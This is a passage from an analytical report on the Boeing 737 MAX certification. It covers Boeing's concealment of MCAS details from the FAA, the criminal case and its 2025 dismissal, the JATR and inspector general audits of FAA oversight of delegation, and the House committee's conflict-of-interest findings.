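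Boeing's lack of candour went beyond the crime it admitted. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) compiled a timeline of the certification. According to press accounts of it, Boeing played down MCAS from the start. Boeing decided as early as 2013 to present the system as a modification of existing controls, which suited its aim of minimising training, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* (2020). It also indicated that MCAS would rarely activate, so the FAA did not review the system in detail. When Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down in 2016, it sent the agency no documents explaining the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). A Boeing group separate from the technical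 pilots gave the FAA information on airworthiness, so the two men cannot account for all of this.

Boeing also did not tell the FAA about a simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS activating without a command, a condition he described as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee cited the test as part of a "culture of concealment", as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* recounts. Several employees knew the result but never reported it, because no rule specifically required them to, according to a finding quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

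Prosecutors could build a case on misleading statements about MCAS, but an engineer who did not volunteer a test result had broken no specific requirement. Punishing companies for lying would therefore do little about engineers who don't volunteer information.

Another omission concerned the cockpit message about sensor disagreement. Boeing found in 2017 that the message did not work on some MAX aircraft, but it told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told a House hearing in May 2019 that he was unhappy to have learned of the problem 13 months after Boeing did. But Steve Dickson, who became Administrator later that year, told senators in June 2020 that both Boeing and the FAA had made mistakes.

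### The criminal case since 2021

The 2021 agreement cost Boeing just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved because the MAX did not need full-flight simulator training. This was the lowest penalty in a range that went up to twice that amount.

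Prosecutors later charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, with fraud. A Texas jury, the only one to try either of the two pilots, acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict does not undo Boeing's admission, because Forkner was not a party to the agreement and the jury considered charges of defrauding airlines, not of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the conspiracy charge, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal and sent the two sides back to negotiate. On 29 May 2025 they signed a non-prosecution agreement, and prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation,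 and safety and quality measures. It also reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He thought that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" to keep the flying public safe (Insurance Journal, 2026), but that he had no authority to reject it. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. Thirty-one victims' families asked an appeals court to revive the prosecution, while Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 supported the settlement (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*).

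The Fifth Circuit ruled against the families on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Three judges held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights to consultation and fair treatment, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. They also held that the families' challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, because Boeing's breach had already released the government from it. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had rejected their challenge in 2023 as too early and now rejected it as too late. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing therefore has no conviction for the deception it admitted,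 although prosecutors can bring the charge again if it breaches the 2025 agreement.

This history counts against the view that Boeing's conduct was the whole problem and that penalties and new managers would fix it. Boeing paid the money, replaced much of its top leadership and reorganised its safety functions, yet three years later prosecutors still judged its safeguards against fraud inadequate. They did not allege a new deception of the FAA, but Boeing had breached the compliance conditions that it had accepted to avoid a trial.

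### Would the deception have worked without delegation?

The Aircraft Evaluation Group consisted of FAA employees, and the agency had not delegated their judgment about training to Boeing. According to the statement of facts, the technical pilots' job was to give the group information, not to make findings for it. If the FAA had abolished Boeing's ODA in 2015, the two pilots could still have sent the same emails to the same officials. This deception is therefore not direct evidence against delegation, although critics can point to ODA unit members who failed to pass on other information.

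Returning certification work to the government would not necessarily remove the manufacturer's influence. The FAA did not delegate the MCAS findings when it reviewed the redesigned aircraft, but Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The investigators also thought that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes, so the lack of candour may not have been limited to Boeing.

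The case against Boeing is weaker on what the FAA could have known, because FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. They were on the airworthiness side of the agency, which helps explain the Justice Department's statement that Boeing had informed people responsible for airworthiness. The engineers most concerned with certification and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known. Those officials had an interest in saying so, but Boeing's own admission supports at least the training staff. The information that would have exposed the deception was already inside the FAA in 2016, but nobody passed it to the training staff.

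Boeing could exploit this gap because, as the Special Committee noted, the training specialists might not hear about late design changes. In 2017 the group agreed to leave out a flight-control function based on emails from Boeing. A routine notice from the flight-test staff would have corrected the group's misunderstanding whether or not the technical pilots were honest. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG recommended that the FAA formally document the group's approvals and its role in flight tests, and the OIG's website lists the recommendation as still open.

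Even if Boeing had been completely honest with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the crashes might still have happened. The group decided on training and the contents of the manuals but did not approve the design. If it had known about MCAS's low-speed range, it might have required simulator training or a description of the system, and the Lion Air crew might then have understood what was happening. It might also have alerted the certification engineers. But MCAS would still have relied on a single sensor unless someone asked for a different design.

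The deception explains the second crash less well than the first. The Fifth Circuit, in its summary of the facts, attributed both to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. But after the first crash, Lion Air, the Aircraft Evaluation Group learned that MCAS could activate at low speed, and the FAA knew that the system might have played a part in the accident. Boeing was still giving the group misleading accounts of how MCAS had come to be left out, but the FAA, despite what it knew, waited more than two months after the crash to begin reviewing its certification of MCAS.

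### Two pilots or a company's incentives

Boeing's messages show how strongly it wanted Level B. In November 2014 the second technical pilot wrote that nothing could be allowed to jeopardise it. A month later the chief technical pilot predicted that colleagues would blame him for costing the company tens of millions of dollars if it lost Level B. On 10 November 2016, five days before the simulator session, he warned colleagues against telling the FAA about a change to another part of the flight controls. He said the programme had a directive not to create differences from the previous 737, and that admitting to one would threaten the training decision they had already won.

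The pressure came partly from Boeing's customers. AirInsight cites a December 2011 contract that committed Boeing to give Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, a discount if the aircraft required too much training. Boeing had also launched the MAX to compete with a rival's more efficient model, and cheap training gave airlines that already flew the 737 a reason not to switch. The man responsible for telling the FAA the truth about MCAS therefore expected to be blamed if doing so made training more expensive.

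These incentives do not excuse the deception, since other Boeing employees under the same commercial pressure told FAA airworthiness staff about the change, and a senior engineer answered the chief technical pilot honestly when he asked about it. But the incentives make the deception much less surprising, and replacing the two pilots would have left their successors with the same conflict. Boeing's reforms suggest that it recognised this. It moved the technical pilots out of the business units, put them under the chief engineer, and wrote new rules for how they communicate with the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

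Other manufacturers also save their customers money when a regulator requires less training, so the FAA should have expected some of them to be less than candid. Federal fraud law already prohibited what Boeing admitted its technical pilots did, and the threat of prosecution did not stop them. The FAA could have protected itself better by making sure its own flight-test staff, certification engineers and training specialists worked from the same description of the aircraft.

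## The case that the FAA's supervision failed: the international review and the inspector general

The most detailed criticism of the FAA's supervision came from the JATR, the international panel that reported in October 2019, and from the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which independently audits the FAA. Neither wanted to end delegation, but both thought it needs close supervision and found that the FAA had not supervised Boeing closely enough. The inspector general had published warnings in 2011 and 2015, before the FAA certified the MAX.

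### The international review

Christopher Hart, who chaired the JATR, had led the NTSB and had worked at the FAA for 14 years. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members on the team had worked on certifying the MAX. According to Hart's *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* (2019), the FAA did not pay him for chairing the team, and he was not an expert in certification and so was not attached to the way the agency had always done it. The team met three times in Seattle, for four weeks in all, and one of its seven subgroups studied the ODA.

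The FAA limited the Joint Authorities Technical Review to the flight control system and did not ask the team to assign blame or advise on when the MAX should fly again. The team did not measure how many members agreed with each recommendation, so any one of them may have had the support of nearly everyone or of a single member. The findings carry more weight than the recommendations because the review used the word "finding" only for conclusions the team drew from the evidence. Boeing and the FAA also had a chance to correct the facts before publication.

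The members declined to judge the ODA concept, but they noted that most aviation authorities delegate and that designees give a regulator a pool of expertise. Hart told senators that some delegation would probably become more necessary because regulators were finding it harder to hire and keep leading technologists. The members concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA takes an adequate part in the work and its oversight. The JATR found that the FAA had not done so on the MAX. Too few of its specialists took part, and the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

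### The FAA's Boeing office

In R5, its recommendation on delegation, the JATR asked the FAA to review the staffing of the BASOO, the office that supervised Boeing. The office had 45 staff when the team examined it. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, and they supervised an ODA of about 1,500 people, more than 60 per engineer. They had to cover the 737, 747, 767, 777 and 787 with two technical staff for each programme, some of them new engineers with limited airworthiness experience. The FAA's certification staff also included very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although both crashes depended on how the pilots responded to the aircraft.

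The ratio alone proves little, because supervisors don't repeat all the work of the people they supervise. Twenty-four good engineers might be enough to check the riskiest decisions of 1,500. But the BASOO's engineers also made the findings of compliance on retained items, which took time from supervision. The JATR thought that 24 might be too few to do both. It could not establish how experienced the 18 less senior engineers were, and it published no estimate of the hours the work required. The JATR's experienced regulators made a reasonable judgment that the office was short of staff, but they did not demonstrate it.

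An office short of experienced engineers may also delegate work that it ought to keep. In R5, the team asked for enough staff that a lack of engineers would not constrain decisions about what to retain. On the MAX, the FAA first retained and later delegated system safety documents related to MCAS, among other items. The team did not think that the FAA commonly let companies accept their own certification plans, though it had not studied other ODAs exhaustively. The team also could not tell how the FAA decided which items its own engineers should see. Other authorities publish criteria for this, such as how critical or novel an item is.

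The JATR found that the BASOO's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had not taken part in the work. If so, each item the office delegated because it lacked experts left it with less expertise to supervise the next one.

The JATR gave little support for its belief that more FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. It did not explain what the FAA's engineers would have noticed or which change they would have demanded. It found that Boeing's certification documents did not make key details of MCAS clear to the FAA's technical staff, so a larger staff might have read the same incomplete documents. Its engineers might have asked for the missing details, but that would have depended on their experience as much as their number.

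### Pressure and filtered contact

The JATR reported signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's engineering unit, which it thought might result from conflicting priorities and a working environment that did not support the FAA's requirements. It described no particular cases, but it recorded that the BASOO had interviewed unit members, made a finding about undue pressure and obtained a corrective action. The FAA's supervisors had therefore noticed the problem. The agency later proposed a $1.07 million penalty over the structure of Boeing's ODA at its South Carolina site, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The BASOO had collected findings and corrective actions on Boeing since 2009, and the JATR advised the FAA to search them for recurring problems.

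Boeing's procedures also restricted what unit members could tell the FAA. Members with a question or difficulty had to try to resolve it inside the company's unit before involving the BASOO's experts. Boeing allowed direct contact only on technical matters, and only to help members better understand a method of showing compliance that the FAA had already documented. Members then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

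Some filtering is reasonable, because a company with 1,500 people acting for the FAA needs them to interpret the rules consistently, and the agency's 24 engineers could not have answered every question. But unit members were supposed to represent the FAA. An engineer who doubted that a design complied and thought managers would not welcome the doubt could not easily raise it with the agency without the company finding out. The JATR wanted unit members to be able to communicate openly with FAA engineers, without fear of punishment.

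These procedures could count as a fault in Boeing's execution because Boeing wrote them, but the FAA must approve an ODA holder's procedures manual. The JATR found that Boeing's manual referred readers to separate internal documents, whereas other ODA holders put everything in one manual. The FAA could have insisted that Boeing do the same, and could have objected to limits on contact between its engineers and the unit members who represented them. Unlike other manuals, Boeing's also barred unit members from recommending approval of flight test reports whose approval the FAA retained. The agency therefore received those reports without a signed opinion from the Boeing engineers who were supposed to act on its behalf.

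The JATR also saw a fundamental problem that more engineers and freer communication would not solve. Regulations and standards cannot anticipate every way in which complex systems will interact, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe. More thorough compliance checks would not necessarily catch a hazard that the rules overlooked, so the team also wanted the FAA to question manufacturers' assumptions and demand substantive support for them. This partly agrees with the Special Committee, which blamed outdated assumptions about pilots, but the JATR thought that challenging such assumptions was part of the FAA's job.

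### The 2011 audit

Representative Daniel Lipinski asked for the inspector general's first ODA audit because he worried that companies could choose the people who acted for the FAA with little or no oversight. The audit, *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (DOT OIG, 2011), ran from August 2009 to May 2011. Auditors visited five of the ten FAA offices that certify aircraft, as well as Boeing, Cessna and Bombardier-Learjet, and interviewed FAA engineers, ODA unit members and a representative of the engineers' union. They found no conflict between the ODA program and federal law.

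They did find confusion about how the FAA should oversee a company's choice of unit members. After two years, an ODA holder could normally select members without the agency's agreement. Only three of the five offices checked a prospective member's record in the FAA's database of designees, and staff disagreed about whether the check continued after the two years. The FAA did not require its offices to track unit members by name, so someone who had performed badly as an individual designee could become a unit member.

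Three cases at one manufacturer, which the auditors did not name, illustrated the risk:

- A unit member decided that an aircraft's fuel system complied with the rules, though FAA engineers thought that the rules clearly said otherwise. The engineers insisted that the manufacturer remove his authority. The company argued for nearly a year before suspending him temporarily, and he went on approving data for the FAA in the meantime. The agency removed him permanently only after the auditors' visit.
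- The manufacturer consulted the FAA about whom to appoint to a key ODA position. FAA managers approved the candidate to whom the agency's own engineers had objected most.
- The company promoted a former designee to a management post in the ODA, although FAA evaluations had noted a consistent lack of integrity and recommended that he never represent the agency again. FAA engineers told the auditors that the company hoped to make him the ODA's administrator, which had not happened by January 2011.

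The evidence for these cases came largely from FAA engineers, who were losing direct control over designees under the ODA and so had some reason to dislike it. But there were records of poor performance, and the FAA eventually removed the unit member, which suggests that his critics were right.

The auditors also examined older FAA audits of companies that later became ODA holders. They found 45 instances between 2005 and 2008 suggesting that the FAA had not carefully reviewed a certification plan before the work began. One plan had not shown compliance with specific rules on flight control design. These lapses happened under the company schemes that existed before the ODA, but the ODA kept most of the same oversight methods. After the initial review of a plan, a year or more could pass before FAA engineers looked at the company again.

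The FAA used a software tool called Risk Based Resource Targeting to score projects so that its engineers could concentrate on the most dangerous ones, but the tool did not work well. It met only two of the nine principles in the FAA's own risk assessment policy. It gave a breach of the rules on critical flight controls the same weight as a missing no-smoking sign, and it rated one project as low risk although the company was new. It also froze, and engineers reported that an assessment could take weeks or months. The FAA withdrew it in August 2009, leaving engineers to choose projects by their own judgment.

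DOT OIG made six recommendations, including a standard process for removing unit members, better training in enforcement and repairs to the risk tool. The FAA agreed with five and partly agreed with the other. It called a database of all unit members impractical and offered to track only those whom companies had removed over their performance. The auditors replied that poor performers could leave before being removed. They also wanted interim guidance immediately, because the FAA did not plan to change its rules until September 2012.

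### The 2015 audit

Peter DeFazio, who later led the House investigation of the MAX, asked the inspector general whether the FAA had the staff and tools to oversee ODA holders. The audit reported in DOT OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) ran from May 2014 to August 2015, during the MAX's certification. The auditors examined six manufacturers, including Boeing, and the FAA offices that oversaw them. They chose five of the manufacturers at random from 46 and added the sixth to include an engine maker.

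The FAA used a computer model to estimate how many staff it needed, but the model used the same average oversight time for every ODA holder, whatever its size. It left out the BASOO, the agency's largest ODA office with about 40 staff, because a manager considered Boeing unusual and wanted to improve the rest of the model before adding the office. The FAA therefore did not know whether the BASOO had enough people for its workload. At four of the six offices, team leaders complained about staffing and a backlog of projects awaiting approval. One manager who asked for more people had to negotiate to borrow them from another office, which took about six months and provided only limited help.

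The FAA also did not use its existing staff well. Of the 159 inspectors and engineers on the six oversight teams, 70 did not complete the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014. Some may have thought they had complied, since many teams believed one inspection for each technical specialty was enough, while the FAA's policy office expected one from every member. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff who worked on the FAA's behalf and reviewed the work of nine. The inspector general's statistician thought almost 60 would be an appropriate sample. Another 411 such staff worked at suppliers' sites, and the FAA reviewed 16 of them.

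Much of the oversight that did take place dealt with trivial matters. About half of the FAA's 123 findings in biennial audits of five companies concerned minor issues, such as the use of a marketing name instead of a company's official name. The agency and one company took more than a year to settle a case over informal notes left in a project folder. Four of the companies' self-audits mentioned employees' concerns about undue pressure, but FAA offices used such audits inconsistently. Only one of the six offices used data to plan its inspections, through a system its own staff had begun to develop.

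This is strong evidence that the FAA supervised ODA holders poorly in general, but weaker evidence about the certification of MCAS. Many of the figures concern manufacturing staff, while the MAX's flaw was in its design. The auditors also combined the inspection results of all six teams, so the 70 who fell short may have included few from the BASOO. The evidence most relevant to the MAX is that the FAA had no estimate of the staff its Boeing office needed and no tool to direct them to the most dangerous work.

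The FAA replied that without the ODA programme, American aircraft production and repairs would suffer unacceptable delays. It agreed fully with six of the nine recommendations and partly with the other three. It promised to give its oversight teams risk-based tools by 31 March 2017, about three weeks after it certified the MAX 8. The inspector general's office still listed that recommendation, *Develop and implement system-based evaluation criteria and risk-based tools* (DOT OIG, 2015), as open in May 2024.

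### The audits after the crashes

Nine days after the second crash, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao asked the inspector general for a factual history of the MAX's certification, and several members of Congress made similar requests. The resulting June 2020 timeline makes no recommendations. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) described it as the most extensive account of the approval to that date. The timeline supplied much of the evidence about Boeing's lack of candour. It also covers the FAA's oversight of the ODA programme, in which Boeing, the FAA and the auditors were all identifying problems while the FAA was certifying the MAX. The inspector general noted that these problems were not specific to the MAX but may have affected its certification.

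The DOT inspector general's full audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, followed on 24 February 2021. The auditors agreed with the Special Committee that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but thought the process and its guidance were poor. FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA still had no risk-based approach to overseeing ODA holders, and the BASOO's engineers were still struggling to combine certification with oversight. The ODA's structure did not ensure that Boeing's unit members were independent enough.

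Diaz (2021), in *Watchdog Faults FAA for Significant Misunderstanding of Flight System*, reported that the auditors also found FAA managers "too deferential to Boeing". Some staff described occasions when managers had seemed to agree with them in internal meetings, then decided in Boeing's favour after talking to the company. These were the staff's impressions, and the managers may have changed their minds because Boeing had a good argument. But the 2011 auditors had heard a similar complaint about the appointment to a key ODA position, and in 2015 FAA officials acknowledged that disagreements between managers and oversight teams were hard to resolve. The 2021 audit may understate the problem if, as Senate Commerce Committee investigators suspected, senior FAA leaders obstructed the inspector general's work.

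The auditors made 14 recommendations. Shepardson (2021) reported in *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX* that the FAA accepted all of them and said it had already made substantial progress. But the auditors thought that "much work remains", Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. By June 2026 the inspector general's office listed only two of the 14 as open. The FAA still had to update the rule on changed products, which governs amended type certificates, and improve the Aircraft Evaluation Group's procedures.

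The FAA has therefore probably done most of what the auditors asked, including their recommendations on Boeing's ODA. But the inspector general's audits treat a recommendation as open only until the agency completes the action it planned, such as issuing guidance or creating a process, so closing one does not show that FAA engineers now catch more errors. In 2015, FAA officials said they were still finding that oversight teams felt unable to impose penalties, even though most team members had received the enforcement training that auditors recommended in 2011.

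### Why the weakness was not a one-off

Boeing's technical pilots deceived the FAA about one system on one aircraft, but the FAA struggled to direct its oversight to the most dangerous work from at least August 2009, when it withdrew its faulty risk tool, until the 2021 audit. This problem affected other manufacturers too, and whistleblowers who spoke to Senate Commerce Committee staff also described understaffed FAA oversight offices and undue pressure at different manufacturers. Auditors reported the problem in 2011 and 2015 and found it again after two crashes, so it can't be a lapse by a few officials who happened to be working on the MAX.

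The weakness is especially serious because the FAA had justified the ODA as a way to free its staff for more critical tasks. It no longer expected its engineers to review everyone who acted for it, but it had neither a working risk tool nor adequate data to identify the critical tasks that should fill the freed time. The objector who in 2005 predicted weaker technical oversight was therefore closer to the truth than the FAA, at least for the programme's first decade.

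The inspector general and the JATR made compatible recommendations, though they appear to conflict. In 2015 the inspector general faulted the FAA for concentrating on individual projects and personnel, and wanted it to assess whole companies. Four years later the JATR asked for more direct FAA involvement in the safety-critical parts of projects. A regulator can do both if it spends less time on routine work and more on new or dangerous designs. The inspector general's auditors had described systems-based oversight as a way to focus on innovative designs. But an agency that reduces its oversight of individual projects without knowing which ones are dangerous will sometimes reduce its oversight of a dangerous one.

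These weaknesses affected the whole programme, and about 80 companies held an ODA in 2015. Poor supervision therefore cannot by itself explain why Boeing, and not another manufacturer, built MCAS as it did. Boeing's decisions are an essential part of the explanation. But supervision exists to catch a company's mistakes, and if other companies did not make the same mistake, that is no evidence that the FAA would have caught it. The long record of weak supervision makes the FAA's failure to understand MCAS less surprising, just as Boeing's commercial incentives make its pilots' deception less surprising.

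The audits show that the FAA was an unreliable safeguard, but not that a reliable one would have caught the MAX's flaw. A risk tool ranks projects by what engineers enter into it, and Boeing had played down MCAS, so even a good tool might have scored it as a minor change. The FAA's engineers would still have needed the time and inclination to question Boeing's description.

### Whether auditors always ask for more oversight

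Members of Congress who were already worried about delegation requested the 2011 and 2015 audits. The auditors looked for defects and did not compare the ODA with any alternative. They did not count the design errors that unit members missed or ask whether FAA staff would have missed fewer. An audit of an FAA that did all its own certification work would probably also have found backlogs, inexperienced engineers and poor computer systems. Someone who believes delegation works well could therefore accept most of the findings and regard them as ordinary administrative failings.

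But in 2015 the auditors complained that the FAA was wasting much of its oversight effort on paperwork, and they mainly wanted it to choose its targets better, not just to do more oversight. Some of their findings were also favourable to the FAA. They found in 2011 that the ODA was consistent with federal law, and in 2021 that the FAA had followed its process in certifying the MAX. According to the news site HSToday, they found in a later audit that the FAA's steps after the crashes were broadly in line with its normal way of assessing risk, though they had reservations.

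The best evidence that the defects were serious is the FAA's response. Its agreement with recommendations in 2011 and 2015 means little by itself, because agencies often find it easier to accept recommendations than to argue. But the FAA also set its own deadlines for repairing its oversight and missed an important one by more than seven years. If the defect had been trivial, the agency could have said so in 2015 instead of promising to repair it.

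### Would more engineers be enough?

If the FAA's supervision failed for lack of staff, doubling the BASOO's 24 engineers would cost far less than ending delegation and replacing a Boeing unit of 1,500. The FAA could also keep the benefits that the JATR saw in delegation, including access to industry's expertise. This is the most persuasive reply to the view that a decade of critical audits is an argument against delegation itself. The inspector general also called delegation an essential part of meeting the FAA's certification goals.

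The FAA's management is separate from the idea of delegation in principle, but the two are connected in practice. The FAA delegates partly because it lacks engineers, so the agencies that rely most on delegation are likely to be the least able to supervise it. New staff would also need experience that comes only from real certification work, much of which the companies now do. As the JATR pointed out, training entry-level recruits takes up senior engineers' time, so hiring them could reduce the BASOO's capacity before increasing it.

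Hiring more staff would also do little about managers who side with the manufacturer, because they could still reject the additional technical advice. In the 2011 case, managers approved a candidate for the ODA position over the objections of FAA engineers who knew him. In the disputes that staff described in 2021, engineers believed that their managers had overruled them after hearing from Boeing.

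## The House majority's case that the arrangement carries a built-in conflict of interest

The JATR and the inspector general accepted delegation and wanted the FAA to supervise it better. The Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further, arguing in September 2020 that the FAA's arrangement with Boeing creates "inherent conflicts of interest" because the people who judge Boeing's designs for the government work for Boeing. It also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulates.

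If the conflict is inherent, better supervision can limit the damage but not remove the conflict. No other official inquiry into the MAX challenged delegation itself so directly, although the majority did not ask Congress to end it.

### The investigation and the Republican response

DeFazio and Larsen opened the House Transportation Committee's investigation in March 2019, within days of the second crash. Over 18 months the committee held five hearings and sent 23 oversight letters. It also conducted some two dozen formal interviews and received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, according to its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Its staff questioned Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, and Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety. The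 records included Boeing's internal emails and meeting records, which the Special Committee lacked.

The staff grouped their findings under five themes:

- production pressure at Boeing
- faulty assumptions about MCAS and about pilots
- a culture of concealment
- "conflicted representation", meaning unit members who did not tell the FAA what they knew
- Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight, especially through managers who overruled the agency's own experts

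The complaint about production pressure mostly concerns Boeing's conduct, but it also bears on the conflict of interest because unit members worked under the same deadlines as everyone else. Senior officials on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training, which could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

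Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse it. Sam Graves, their senior member, said the Democrats had started from the conclusion that the system was broken and "worked backwards", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. He and Garret Graves called it a "partisan investigative report" in a joint statement quoted by Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

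The timing gives the complaint some support. The majority published preliminary findings in March 2020, announced in the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020), before its staff interviewed Teal and Leverkuhn in May. Partisan authors could choose which documents to quote and how angrily to describe them, but much of the evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and test records. Boeing and the FAA also responded mildly. Boeing told CBS News that it had learned hard lessons from its mistakes, and the FAA said it looked forward to working with the committee on improvements.

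Levin reported that DeFazio summed up the MAX as "compliant and not safe". The majority's report treats this as clear evidence that the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed. It is good evidence against the standards, but it does not show that company employees applied them worse than FAA engineers would have. The majority needed evidence about the unit members themselves to show that.

### Why employment matters

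Boeing pays and supervises its unit members, whom the House report calls authorized representatives, so it has a great deal of control over their promotion. A unit member who finds a design noncompliant can delay a programme and cost the company money. This conflict can affect judgment even if nobody gives an improper order, since an engineer who expects to need the goodwill of colleagues and managers may accept a doubtful explanation from them.

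Three unions that represent FAA staff had made a similar argument in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX 8. They were responding to a reorganisation that, by their account, would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent. They wrote that the assumption that a company with large financial incentives would always make the right findings "contradicts human nature". They predicted that audits months or years later would probably miss unsafe features, and that airlines would then put many unsafe aircraft into service. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' work, but their prediction was specific and a fair description of what happened with the MAX.

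The conflict is older than the ODA, because many individual designees also worked for manufacturers, but the House staff thought the ODA had made it worse. Individual designees dealt regularly with the FAA, whereas Boeing's managers and advisers stand between ODA unit members and the agency's experts. The FAA wanted this buffer partly so that its experts would receive fewer questions from Boeing.

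The committee quotes the Seattle Times, which spoke to a former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems. The engineer recalled that designees under the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and thought that this check had gone. This is one engineer's recollection, but it identifies what changed. Boeing paid the engineers under both systems, but the FAA had more power over them under the old one.

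### What the unit members knew

The committee's main evidence is four incidents in which Boeing unit members did not pass important information to the FAA. The staff conceded that not all of the incidents broke FAA rules. Some of the incidents support the conflict argument better than others.

The clearest example concerns how Boeing described MCAS. In June 2013 Boeing employees met to discuss how to present the system. Their minutes recorded a concern that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which the 737 already had. A unit member agreed to this plan, and the committee found no evidence that the member told the FAA. In September 2020 a Boeing lawyer wrote to the committee that the participants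 had merely agreed to keep the name, but left out the plan, in the same record, for describing MCAS to outsiders.

The minutes record a commercial motive for playing down a safety-related system, and someone authorized to represent the FAA accepted it. An FAA engineer would have had no such reason to agree. Unit members also have ordinary jobs at Boeing, and the law requires them to be independent only while performing a delegated function. A member who learned of the plan at an ordinary design meeting might therefore have felt no duty to report it, and the rules did not require the member to act on it as the FAA's representative.

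In a simulator test in November 2012, over four years before certification, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four unit members knew about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of sharing the documents with the agency and said it was not required to.

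One pilot's slow response was a reason to doubt the four seconds that federal guidance allowed, and a regulator would have wanted to know about it, although it does not prove that most pilots would have been too slow. It is less certain that the members kept quiet out of loyalty to Boeing. Teal, the chief project engineer, told committee staff that he had not known about the result when he approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He said he also had not known that the system relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Employees who wanted to protect Boeing would have had no reason to keep these facts from the engineer responsible for the aircraft, so the silence seems to have resulted at least partly from poor communication throughout the company.

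In December 2015, a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft. A unit member questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activation and was also concerned about faulty sensor data. Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted these concerns. The company decided that there was "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could over time find the aircraft badly out of trim. This happened on both flights that crashed.

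These members raised their doubts with colleagues rather than suppressing them to please their employer, but the colleagues explained the doubts away and the FAA never heard them. The JATR criticised the procedures that required members to try to resolve questions inside Boeing first, and those procedures made this outcome likely. An honest engineer on Boeing's payroll saw the danger, which counts against the view that company employees cannot make good judgments about their employer's products. But a good judgment had little effect when the rules gave colleagues the first chance to reject it.

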